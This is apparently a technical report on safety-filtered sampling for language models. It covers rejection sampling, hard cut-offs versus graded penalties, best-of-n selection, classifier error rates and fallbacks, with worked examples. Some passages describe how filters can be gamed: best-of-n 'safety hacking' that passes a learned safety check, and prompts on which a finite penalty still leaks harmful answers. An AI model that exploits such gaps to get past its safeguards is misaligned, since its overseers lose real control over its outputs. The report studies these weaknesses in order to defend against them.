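# Safety-Filtered Sampling: How Rejecting or Reranking Outputs Changes a Policy's Distribution

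## What a safety filter does to a sampler

A safety filter checks what a generative model or a trained agent is about to produce and stops the outputs it predicts to be harmful. The model supplies candidates, which may be single words, whole answers or actions. A second system, usually a smaller model known as a safety classifier, scores each candidate, and the filter rejects those with bad scores or makes them less likely. *Towards Safer Generative Language Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) surveys the early methods and places such measures late in the process. Developers first clean the training data and fine-tune the model, then adjust how it picks words, and finally set rules for handling the finished response. Some systems of that period gave a preset reply whenever they detected a sensitive topic.

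Some of the most capable public models now have safety filters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. If a classifier flagged a request, a less capable model answered it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic acknowledged that some flagged requests were harmless.

A generative model is a sampler, which means it can give different answers to the same question, each with some probability. These probabilities sum to one, so if the system draws again whenever the filter rejects an output, the rejected outputs' probability moves to the outputs the filter accepts. If the filter's classifier were perfect, only harmful outputs would lose probability. Real classifiers also reject some harmless outputs and accept some harmful ones, which raises the question of when a filter built on one still enforces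 the limit its builders intended.

### Policies, scores and temperature

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The base policy, written π, is the policy before any filtering. Many policies start from a numerical score for each action and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which physicists know as the Boltzmann distribution:

π(a) = exp(score(a)/T) / Σ exp(score(b)/T), with the sum running over all actions b.

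T is the temperature. Suppose three candidate answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Lowering T to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

A softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so a low temperature can make a badly scored output rare but cannot rule it out. The odds between two actions, π(a)/π(b) = exp((score(a) − score(b))/T), depend only on those two scores, so filtering out a third action and rescaling the remaining probabilities leaves the odds unchanged.

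Language models apply the softmax one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing new scores after each choice. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.18. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, accordingly define a language model as a probability distribution over strings. A filter can act on whole strings or on single tokens, and the two do not always produce the same distribution.

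Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, uses a wider framework called the Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a reward, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone. The policy assigns a distribution over actions to every state. In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a set-up, with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, given only when the response is complete. For a robot or a software agent, the next state may be uncertain and the action irreversible, so the filter has to intervene before the action is executed. Researchers call such a filter a shield.

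### What a safety classifier reports

Most safety classifiers return a number, which a threshold turns into a decision. In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) reject an answer y when its predicted harm t(y) reaches the threshold, which is 0.5 in their experiments. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) score safety rather than harm and accept an answer when its score is at least b. From here on, the score is a penalty c that rises with predicted harm, and the filter accepts a candidate when c is below the threshold. The accepted set contains everything that passes, including unsafe outputs that pass by mistake.

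Some classifiers can judge a response before it is finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one version that judges finished responses and another that labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the model generates it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compute a probability of harm from the internal activations of the model that is writing the answer. They average the signal over a window of recent tokens because otherwise one token with an odd activation could cause the classifier to flag a harmless answer.

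A classifier can err by accepting an unsafe output or by rejecting a safe one, and the literature has no settled names for these errors. Ball and Haupt call an unnecessary refusal a false positive. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, which studies programs that must pass a set of tests, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) instead use the term for a faulty program that passes, and Wachi and colleagues likewise use it for an unsafe output that the filter accepts. These uses differ because a harm detector returns a positive when it finds harm, while a verifier returns one when the output is good enough to use. Einbinder and colleagues use a term from statistics, type-I error, for cases where their method interferes with a generation that would have ended safely.

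In this report, the miss rate is the share of truly unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of truly safe outputs that it rejects. The residual unsafe rate is the share of returned outputs that are unsafe. It depends on both of these rates and on how often the base policy produces unsafe outputs.

Moving a classifier's threshold to catch more harm also causes more false rejections. Builders usually set a limit on false rejections and catch as much harm as they can within it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes searching for the threshold setting that caught the most attacks while adding at most 0.5% to the false rejections on a collection of real multi-turn chats. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of a successor system so that it refused 0.1% of such chats. Anthropic describes the choice of threshold as a safety margin, a band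 of mostly benign requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution, and made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin, but it causes fewer false rejections than Fable 5 did at launch.

A threshold only helps if the scores are spread out enough to separate candidates. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard model that writes out its reasoning with one that outputs only a label. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at practically zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm when false rejections were capped at 1%. The label-only guard's scores tracked its accuracy well and left room to adjust the threshold. Guard models also differ widely in which error they make more often, even at their standard settings. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of 18 guard models, found that the ShieldGemma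 models and LlamaGuard-2 had far higher false rejection rates than miss rates.

A classifier's measured error rates also depend on the prompts used to test it and the reference used to decide what is unsafe. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one public chat collection. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess its own conversations and report that it flagged 78% of the potentially harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate. The miss rate was therefore 22%, but this is measured against a stronger classifier's judgments, so it excludes harm that both systems missed.

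### A worked example

Suppose a base policy gives ordinary safe answers with probability 0.90, safe answers on sensitive subjects with probability 0.08, and unsafe answers with probability 0.02. A safe answer on a sensitive subject might explain how a vaccine is made or what dose of a medicine is dangerous. A safety classifier accepts 99% of the first group, 70% of the second and 10% of the third. The system draws candidates until the classifier accepts one, then returns it.

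| Group | Base policy | Accepted by the classifier | Probability of being drawn and accepted | Share of returned answers | Share with a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe | 0.90 | 99% | 0.891 | 93.9% | 91.8% |
| Sensitive, safe | 0.08 | 70% | 0.056 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Unsafe | 0.02 | 10% | 0.002 | 0.21% | 0% |

The fourth column sums to the acceptance probability, Z = 0.949. Dividing each entry by Z gives each group's share of the returned answers. A perfect filter would accept the two safe groups in full, giving Z = 0.98.

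The filter reduces the share of unsafe answers from 2% to 0.21%. It also reduces the share of sensitive safe answers from 8% to 5.9%. A perfect filter would raise that share slightly, to 8.2%, because the probability of the unsafe answers would be redistributed among all the safe ones. Out of 1,000 draws, the classifier rejects 51, of which 33 are safe.

The false rejection rate over all safe answers is only 3.4%, an average of 1% in the large group and 30% in the small one. These acceptance rates are invented, but real filters show the same pattern. On ordinary traffic, deployed filters can do much better than 1%. The full system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Filters make more mistakes when the wording is sensitive. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests a guard model on harmless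 prompts that contain language typical of harmful ones. The model wrongly flagged 9.05% of them and missed 3.30% of the harmful prompts in the same test. False rejections can also lower benchmark scores. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a standard set of graduate-level science questions, dropped from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active.

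Two standard measures express how far a filtered distribution Q has moved from a base distribution P:

- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)); over the three groups in the example it is 0.017.
- The total variation distance is ½ Σ |Q(y) − P(y)|, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other; here it is 0.039.

The KL divergence is not symmetric. In the opposite direction, KL(P‖Q) is infinite if the filter gives zero probability to any output the base policy could produce. Both measures also depend on how finely the outputs are divided. Lipkin and colleagues note that restricting a distribution to an accepted set and rescaling it gives a KL divergence of −ln Z. For single answers rather than groups, this is 0.052, because the classifier also removes particular answers within each group.

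A small distance from the base policy doesn't show that a filter is good. The perfect filter has a KL divergence of 0.020 from the base policy, compared with 0.017 for the imperfect one, because it removes all of the unsafe answers. The imperfect filter's total variation from the base policy is 0.039. Sensitive safe answers account for 0.021 of the lost probability and unsafe answers for 0.018, so more than half of the loss falls on safe answers.

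### When a filter is a faithful constraint

People who install a filter usually want unsafe outputs to be rare and the model to otherwise behave as it did before. Einbinder and colleagues aim to preserve the base model's outputs as far as possible while making every response safe. A filter is a faithful constraint if it meets both of the following requirements.

1. The residual unsafe rate stays under a stated limit, on the inputs that the system actually receives and with the selection procedure that it actually uses.
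2. Safe outputs keep their relative odds under the base policy.

At 0.21%, the example meets the first requirement if the limit is 0.5% but not if it is 0.1%. This figure holds only for the inputs behind it, because the 2% of unsafe answers depends on what users ask as well as on the model. If users ask more dangerous questions, the same model will produce more unsafe answers, and the same classifier will let more of them through. The figure also depends on how the system selects an answer. The example returns the first accepted answer, but a system that collects many accepted answers and returns the one with the highest quality score may return unsafe answers far more often if they happen to score higher. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when an answer selected this way passes the learned safety check but violates the true safety criterion.

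Lipkin and colleagues use the second requirement to distinguish true conditioning from other ways of enforcing a constraint. Applied strictly to every output, it allows no false rejections, since rejecting an answer cuts its odds to zero. In practice, one measures how far the odds between meaningful groups have shifted. In the example, the odds of an ordinary safe answer against a sensitive safe one go from 11.25 to 1 under the base policy to 15.9 to 1 after filtering. They grow by a factor of 0.99/0.70, or 1.41, which depends on how unevenly the classifier treats the two groups, not on the total number of false rejections. A much cruder classifier that accepted 70% of both safe groups would have a false rejection rate of 30%, nearly nine times as high, but would leave the odds at 11.25 to 1. It would need more draws per answer, and with the same 10% miss rate its residual unsafe rate would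 be somewhat higher, at 0.29%.

A system can therefore meet one requirement and fail the other. If it answers every question with the same harmless refusal, its residual unsafe rate is zero, but it doesn't preserve the odds among safe answers. A system with no filter preserves those odds exactly but returns unsafe answers 2% of the time. With a fixed classifier, the two requirements often conflict, because a stricter threshold tends to reject sensitive safe answers along with unsafe ones. A better classifier can reduce this conflict. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company added detailed exemptions for benign uses to the rules behind its biology classifier, then retrained it. The new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model, and in the company's checks it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

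## Choosing the target: a hard cut-off or a graded penalty

Before choosing how to filter, a builder has to choose which distribution the filtered system should have. Assume for now that the classifier is always right. A hard cut-off removes every output whose penalty reaches the threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A graded penalty keeps every output possible but makes it less likely the higher its penalty is. Both target distributions have short formulas, and their proofs are nearly the same.

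### The conditioned distribution

Let A be the accepted set. Many distributions put all their probability on A, including one that always returns the same acceptable sentence. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, therefore also ask for the new distribution to differ as little as possible from the base policy. The conditioned distribution meets both conditions:

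π_A(y) = π(y) · 1[y ∈ A] / Z, where Z = Σ π(y) over all y in A.

The term 1[y ∈ A] is 1 for an accepted output and 0 for any other, and Z is the acceptance probability. To see why this is the closest distribution, take any distribution q that has all its probability on A. On that set π(y) = Z · π_A(y), so

KL(q‖π) = Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / (Z · π_A(y)) ] = KL(q‖π_A) − ln Z.

The term −ln Z does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore at q = π_A, where KL(π_A‖π) = −ln Z. This is 0.69 if the filter accepts half of all draws and 4.6 if it accepts 1%. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) uses the same proof for a constraint on a single next token.

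The total variation distance is 1 − Z, because the rejected outputs lose that much probability and the accepted ones gain it. No distribution on A has a smaller distance, but many have the same one. For example, a system could give all the freed probability to one stock refusal, and the distance would still be 1 − Z. Only the KL criterion requires the accepted outputs to share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had.

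Dividing the probability of every accepted output by the same Z keeps the odds between them unchanged. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences about where people first cultivated potatoes. If the base model is 100 times as likely to write "South America", the correct answer, as "Africa", and both sentences satisfy the constraint, the ratio is still 100 after filtering.

There is also a limit on side effects. Let E be any event, such as "the answer contains a factual error". Then

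π_A(E) = π(E and A) / Z ≤ π(E) / Z,

so nothing can become more than 1/Z times as likely as it was. If 3% of the base policy's answers contain a factual error and Z is 0.98, at most 3.06% of the filtered answers do. If Z is 0.05, the bound rises to 60%. The same number determines the cost of sampling, because a system that redraws until it gets an accepted output needs 1/Z draws on average. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call the largest ratio between target and base probabilities the coverage coefficient, and for a hard cut-off it is exactly 1/Z.

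Z, the probability that the base policy produces an acceptable output, varies by prompt. It may be 0.999 for a question about cooking and 0.001 for a request that the base policy nearly always answers harmfully. Suppose that in the second case half of the acceptable outputs are polite refusals and half are garbled text. Conditioning preserves their relative odds, so the conditioned distribution returns garbled text half the time, although the base policy produced it only once in 2,000 draws. The conditioned distribution is therefore a sensible target only where the base policy already produces plenty of good acceptable outputs.

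### The tilted distribution

With a graded penalty, the builder weighs predicted harm against distance from the base policy. The target is the distribution q that minimises

E_q[c] + KL(q‖π) / λ,

where E_q[c] is the average penalty under q. The number λ is positive and sets the strength of the filter: when it is small, moving away from the base policy is expensive. The minimiser is the tilted distribution,

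π_λ(y) = π(y) · exp(−λ c(y)) / Z_λ, where Z_λ = Σ π(y) exp(−λ c(y)) over all y.

Putting this formula into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖π_λ) = KL(q‖π) + λ E_q[c] + ln Z_λ.

The quantity to minimise is therefore [KL(q‖π_λ) − ln Z_λ] / λ, which is smallest when q = π_λ.

Language model developers know this result from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives its optimum as the reference policy times exp(reward/β), rescaled. Setting the reward to −c and β to 1/λ gives the tilted distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the exponential factor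 as evidence about which outputs are good.

A tilt changes the odds between any two outputs with different penalties, including two safe ones. The table below extends the earlier worked example, with a penalty of 0 for ordinary safe answers, 0.3 for safe answers on sensitive subjects and 1 for unsafe answers, and a cut-off at 0.5.

| | Penalty | Base policy | Cut-off | Tilt, λ = 2 | Tilt, λ = 5 |
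|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe | 0 | 90% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 98.0% |
| Sensitive, safe | 0.3 | 8% | 8.2% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Unsafe | 1 | 2% | 0% | 0.29% | 0.015% |
| Average penalty | | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.017 | 0.006 |
| KL from base policy | | 0 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.056 |

At λ = 5 the tilt nearly eliminates unsafe answers but also removes three quarters of the safe answers on sensitive subjects. Increasing λ further would push almost all the probability onto the outputs with the lowest penalty, not bring the result closer to the cut-off column. A tilt approaches the conditioned distribution as λ grows only if every accepted output has the same penalty and every rejected output has a higher one.

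### Penalties, temperature and truncation

Builders often subtract a penalty from an action's score before the softmax, so the penalty's effect depends on the temperature, T. By the earlier formula for odds, a penalty p divides the action's odds by exp(p/T). A penalty of 5 divides them by about 148 at T = 1 but only by 2.7 at T = 5. If two actions start with equal scores and one receives this penalty, its probability falls from 50% to 0.7% at T = 1, and to 27% at T = 5.

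Someone who raises the temperature to get more varied answers therefore also weakens the filter, perhaps without noticing. To keep the tilt fixed, the system has to subtract λc after dividing the scores by T, or subtract Tλc before. A hard cut-off doesn't have this problem because it sets a forbidden action's score to minus infinity, which stays minus infinity at any temperature.

According to its documentation, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, first removes tokens that are not on an allowed list, if there is one, and any forbidden words. It then applies logit biases, which adjust individual tokens' scores, and penalties for repetition. Next it divides the scores by the temperature, and finally it applies top-k or top-p truncation. A safety penalty implemented as a logit bias in vLLM therefore weakens as the temperature rises.

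Top-p truncation keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose the next token is X with probability 0.70, Y with probability 0.22, or W with probability 0.08. X and Y are harmful, the temperature is 1, the penalty for harmful tokens is 5, and p is 0.9.

- If the system truncates first, it keeps X and Y, which add up to 0.92. Both then receive the same penalty, rescaling cancels it out, and the next token is certain to be harmful.
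- If the system applies the penalty first, W rises to 93%. It passes the 0.9 mark alone, so truncation removes X and Y, and the next token is certain to be harmless.

Truncating first keeps out the very unlikely tokens that make text incoherent. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) does it for this reason. It adjusts a model's scores using the difference between a small model trained on non-toxic text and another trained on toxic text, but only for tokens that survive truncation under the base model, so the adjustment can't bring back any others. In a test on non-toxic prompts, this cut the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 continuations from 52% to about 13%, with some loss of fluency. However, the base model's likely tokens probably included harmless ones for most of those prompts, and the order of truncation and adjustment matters most when there are none.

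Temperature also changes which tokens survive truncation. With the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier softmax example and p = 0.9, truncation removes the third answer at T = 1, because the first two add up to 91%. At T = 2 they add up to only 81%, so the third answer stays. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (Dia, 2026) avoids this by keeping every token whose raw score is within a certain number of standard deviations of the top score. Dividing all the scores by the same temperature does not change which tokens qualify.

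### Setting the multiplier

The penalty's strength λ has no natural unit, and builders often choose it by trial and error. It is easier to interpret as the result of a limit on the average penalty. Suppose the builder wants the distribution closest to the base policy among those with an average penalty of at most d. If the base policy already meets the limit, no change is needed. Otherwise the answer is the tilted distribution whose average penalty is exactly d. For any q that meets the limit, the identity above gives

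KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π_λ) − λ E_q[c] − ln Z_λ ≥ −λd − ln Z_λ = KL(π_λ‖π).

The tilted distribution is thus the minimal change that enforces a limit on average, just as the conditioned distribution is the minimal change that enforces a limit on every output. λ is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, which economists would call a shadow price. It is the rate at which the KL divergence grows as the builder tightens the limit. The average penalty under π_λ falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the penalty, so only one value of λ meets the limit exactly, and the average penalty at any other value shows whether to raise or lower λ.

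Safe RLHF, a training method from 2023, maximises helpfulness under a limit of this kind. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes it, the method keeps adjusting λ while it trains the model. In July 2026 Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, showed how to set λ without retraining the model at all. They use a reward model r that scores helpfulness and a cost model c that scores harmfulness, and they limit the average cost to τ. The optimal policy for a prompt x is again a tilt,

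π(y|x) · exp[(r(x,y) − λ c(x,y)) / β] / Z(x),

where β sets how strongly the policy is held to the base model. (Their λ is β times the one used above.) To calibrate λ, they drew 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts from the base model and scored them all. For any trial value of λ, reweighting these 40,000 answers gives an estimate of the average cost under the tilt, and a binary search finds the λ at which this equals the limit. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the results as a safety margin. The finished system draws 20 candidates per prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a form of best-of-n.

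The results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model fine-tuned for the study to follow instructions, show how the sacrifice required for safety grows. Lower cost scores mean greater safety, and the scores can be negative.

| Limit on average cost | Calibrated λ | Average cost of the returned answers |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
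| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The returned answers met every limit for which a λ existed. The loosest limit needed no penalty, while tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 required a λ ten times larger. No λ could reach −5.00, because reweighting can only select from answers the base model gives.

With the limit at −4, Chittepu and colleagues tested the system on 1,024 prompts and used separate reward and cost models to judge the answers. The system balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the model's weights unchanged. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a fine-tuning method, and roughly as harmless, though Safe RLHF did better overall. Without the penalty, the answers were very harmful, and with λ = 2 they were less helpful but hardly any safer.

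A second evaluation is less encouraging. When GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rated the same systems, its scores for best-of-n barely changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the separate scoring models, which suggests that it was mostly rating general quality. This is plausible, but the calibration controls the average of whatever the cost model measures, and the result still leaves some doubt about how much safer the answers would seem to a judge other than a cost model.

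In the theory behind the calibration, the reward, the cost, the tilt and the limit on average cost all apply to complete responses. Best-of-n also ranks complete responses, so the calibrated λ carries over to it, although picking the best of 20 is not quite the same as sampling from the tilted distribution. Chittepu and colleagues warn that n should be at least the number of responses per prompt used in calibration.

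Rohatgi and colleagues show that, to reproduce the tilt exactly, a method that chooses one token at a time would have to multiply each token's base probability by the average of exp[(r − λc)/β] over every way the base model might continue from that token. Nobody can compute that average for a real language model, so token-level methods replace it with a score for the unfinished text. The calibrated λ is then a reasonable starting value, but it doesn't guarantee that the average cost will stay under the limit. In the tests, the separate scoring models rated the token-level methods as less helpful than the fine-tuned model they started from. The strongest token-level method used a component trained to predict how an unfinished answer would turn out.

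### An average limit or a limit on every output

The tilted distribution keeps average harm under a limit, but it can still produce any output that the base policy could. In the three-group example, the average penalty is 0.017 for the tilt with λ = 2 and 0.024 for the cut-off. With a limit of 0.02, the tilt would pass even though 0.29% of its answers are unsafe, and the cut-off would fail even though it produces no unsafe answers. The tilt's average is lower mainly because it suppresses safe answers on sensitive subjects.

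Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem they call safety compensation, in which very safe responses offset unsafe ones in the average. They count a response as safe if its cost is at most 0. If a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit on average cost even though one response is unsafe. Their starting model had an average cost under the limit, but nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer. They then counted negative costs as zero to prevent this offsetting, and the number of unsafe responses fell.

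If the penalty is zero for everything below the threshold and positive only above it, a tilt preserves the relative odds of safe answers just as a cut-off does. But a finite penalty only divides the odds of an unsafe answer by a fixed number, whatever those odds were. With a penalty of 1 and λ = 5, a prompt that draws unsafe answers 2% of the time under the base policy does so 0.014% of the time after the tilt, while a prompt that draws them 90% of the time still does so 5.7% of the time. Someone seeking harmful answers will look for prompts of the second kind, where a cut-off with a perfect classifier would block every unsafe answer.

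Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, argue for a limit that holds in practically every response. They object that a tuned multiplier makes it hard to maximise reward while meeting such a limit. Their method gives each response a safety budget, subtracts costs from it as the text grows, and makes the total cost infinite once the budget runs out. In practice, they replace infinity with a large finite number, use a learned estimate of future costs, and search over continuations. A proof about the ideal method doesn't establish how safe this practical version is, so its safety has to be measured. Its responses were safe 100% of the time when the starting model had safety training and 91% of the time when it did not.

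There are also good arguments for a graded penalty. A cut-off at 0.5 treats outputs with penalties of 0.01 and 0.49 as equally acceptable, and those with 0.51 and 0.99 as equally unacceptable. If harm is a matter of degree, this discards useful information. A graded penalty also limits side effects on every prompt. If penalties lie between 0 and 1, no event can become more than exp(λ) times as likely, however rarely the base policy behaves well. Under a cut-off, that factor can be as large as 1/Z, which has no upper limit. When Z is zero, the conditioned distribution does not exist, and the system has to do something else.

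Finite penalties are also easier to build into training. Peng and colleagues call finding a model that is safe on every response "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". Kim and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a strict cut-off needs a check when the model is used. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) compromises by setting a separate constraint for each training example, allowing some slack and penalising the amount used.

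How much information a cut-off discards depends on what the score measures. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, give the probability that a text is toxic, not how toxic it is. The classifier is more certain that a text scoring 0.7 is toxic than one scoring 0.5, but the first text is not necessarily worse. Tilting by such a score makes uncertain cases rarer, but it does not distinguish a mild insult from a death threat. Many safety classifiers report such probabilities, which weakens the argument for a graded penalty based on degrees of harm unless the builder trains a separate model of severity.

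A builder who cares about severity may still find an average too forgiving. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), by most of the researchers behind the July calibration method, argues that a limit on expected cost can overlook rare but catastrophic outputs. Its method compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with a reference policy's, and can give the worst outcomes extra weight. One such measure is the average over only the worst outputs. In the three-group example, the worst 1% of outputs have an average penalty of 0.50 under the tilt with λ = 2 and 0.30 under the cut-off, so the cut-off does better on this measure even though it did worse on the overall average.

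For the standard set out earlier, a low residual unsafe rate with unchanged odds among safe outputs, the hard cut-off is the natural target as long as the classifier is right and Z is not tiny. A graded penalty suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts, such as rudeness, where the average is what matters. The two also combine. A system can exclude everything outside the accepted set and tilt what remains:

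π(y) · 1[y ∈ A] · exp(−λ c(y)) / Z′,

where Z′ rescales the total to one. With the right λ, this is the closest distribution to the base policy that stays within the accepted set and also keeps the average penalty under a limit. It could rule out instructions for making a weapon altogether while only making insults less common.

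## Filtering finished candidates: resampling, best-of-n and refusal

The simplest filters check an answer only after the model has finished it. They require only the ability to sample and score answers, not access to the model's internals. Because the candidate answers are independent draws from the base policy, we can work out the exact distribution of returned answers for each procedure.

### Drawing again until a candidate passes

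The most direct procedure, known as rejection sampling, discards each rejected candidate and draws a new one. The system returns an accepted output y on try k if the first k − 1 candidates fail, which has probability (1 − Z)^(k−1), and the next candidate is y. Summing over all k gives

π(y) · [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = π(y) / Z.

Resampling until a candidate passes the filter produces exactly the conditioned distribution, and the system never has to calculate Z, the probability that a candidate passes, or the probability of any answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that if a request takes M tries, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals −ln Z on average, which is the KL divergence from the base policy. (The sum is zero if the first candidate passes.) A builder can therefore estimate the divergence from a log of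 retry counts.

Resampling takes an average of 1/Z draws, where Z is the probability that a draw is accepted, but the number varies widely between requests. If Z is 0.01, the average is 100 draws, and one request in twenty needs more than 298. A few difficult prompts can also account for most of the draws. Suppose 99% of prompts have a Z of 0.99 and the other 1% have a Z of 0.001. The average is then 11 draws per request, and the difficult prompts account for 10 of them. Estimating the average from the mean acceptance probability of 98% would give only about 1.02 draws.

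Rejection sampling can also produce the tilted distribution. If no penalty c is negative, the system can accept each candidate with probability exp(−λc) instead of using a fixed threshold. The expected number of draws is then 1/Z_λ, which in the earlier three-group example is 1.06 for λ = 2 and 1.09 for λ = 5. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the steps of a mathematical solution, accepting each step with probability equal to a verifier's score. This is equivalent to comparing the score with a new random threshold each time.

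### A limit on the number of tries

No real system can keep drawing forever, so builders set a maximum number of tries, K, and choose a fallback for when every candidate fails. The fallback then becomes part of the distribution:

[1 − (1 − Z)^K] · π_A + (1 − Z)^K · (fallback).

The table shows how often a system needs the fallback. The first row uses the acceptance probability from the earlier worked example.

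| Z | Average draws with no limit | Fallback used, K = 4 | Fallback used, K = 16 | Tries needed to use the fallback under 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.949 | 1.05 | 0.0007% | practically never | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.3% | 0.0015% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 66% | 19% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 96% | 85% | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.6% | 98% | 4,603 |

The fallback hardly matters on easy prompts, but when a prompt nearly always leads the model to a harmful answer, users see almost nothing but the fallback, so the system's safety depends largely on whether the fallback is safe.

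A limit of K tries also has the benefit of capping how much filtering can amplify any accepted output. It multiplies the output's original probability by [1 − (1 − Z)^K] / Z, which is never more than K. In the earlier example with Z = 0.001, the conditioned distribution returns garbled text half the time. A limit of four tries reduces this to 0.2%, and the fallback is returned in nearly all other cases.

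Another approach is to make acceptable candidates more common before drawing again. *SafeSpec* (2026) retries individual steps of an answer and adds a reflection step for this purpose, because a safe continuation may be nearly impossible to find once an answer has gone wrong. The accepted candidates then keep the relative odds they had under the model after reflection, which may differ from their relative odds under the base policy.

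In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tested a filter that sampled up to four continuations and returned the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the least toxic of the four if none qualified. They then used a different classifier, Perspective API, to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations was probably toxic. The filter reduced this rate from 44% to 5% for non-toxic prompts, but only from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts. It presumably used up all four tries more often on toxic prompts, which would explain part of the difference. The two classifiers may also have disagreed more often about the continuations of toxic prompts.

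### The acceptance floor

Welbl and colleagues also described a way to prevent an endless loop without limiting the number of tries. The filter always accepts a candidate below the toxicity threshold and accepts any other with a small probability ε. The returned distribution is

π(y) · a(y) / [Z + ε(1 − Z)],

where a(y) is 1 for an output below the threshold and ε for any other. This is a tilted distribution with a penalty of 0 or 1 and λ = −ln ε. A floor of 10⁻⁸ gives a λ of about 18.4.

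The average number of draws is at most 1/ε, but with a floor of ε = 10⁻⁸ that limit is 100 million, which Welbl and colleagues acknowledge may be far too slow for some prompts. If a prompt has no acceptable outputs, the floor gives no protection, because the system returns an answer from the unchanged base policy after an average of 100 million draws.

The floor also limits how much a filter can worsen a language model's loss, the standard measure of how well it predicts text. The loss per token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a text, divided by the text's length in tokens, L. Because Z + ε(1 − Z) is at most 1, the filter never reduces any text's probability below ε times its original value. It therefore adds at most

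−ln(ε) / L

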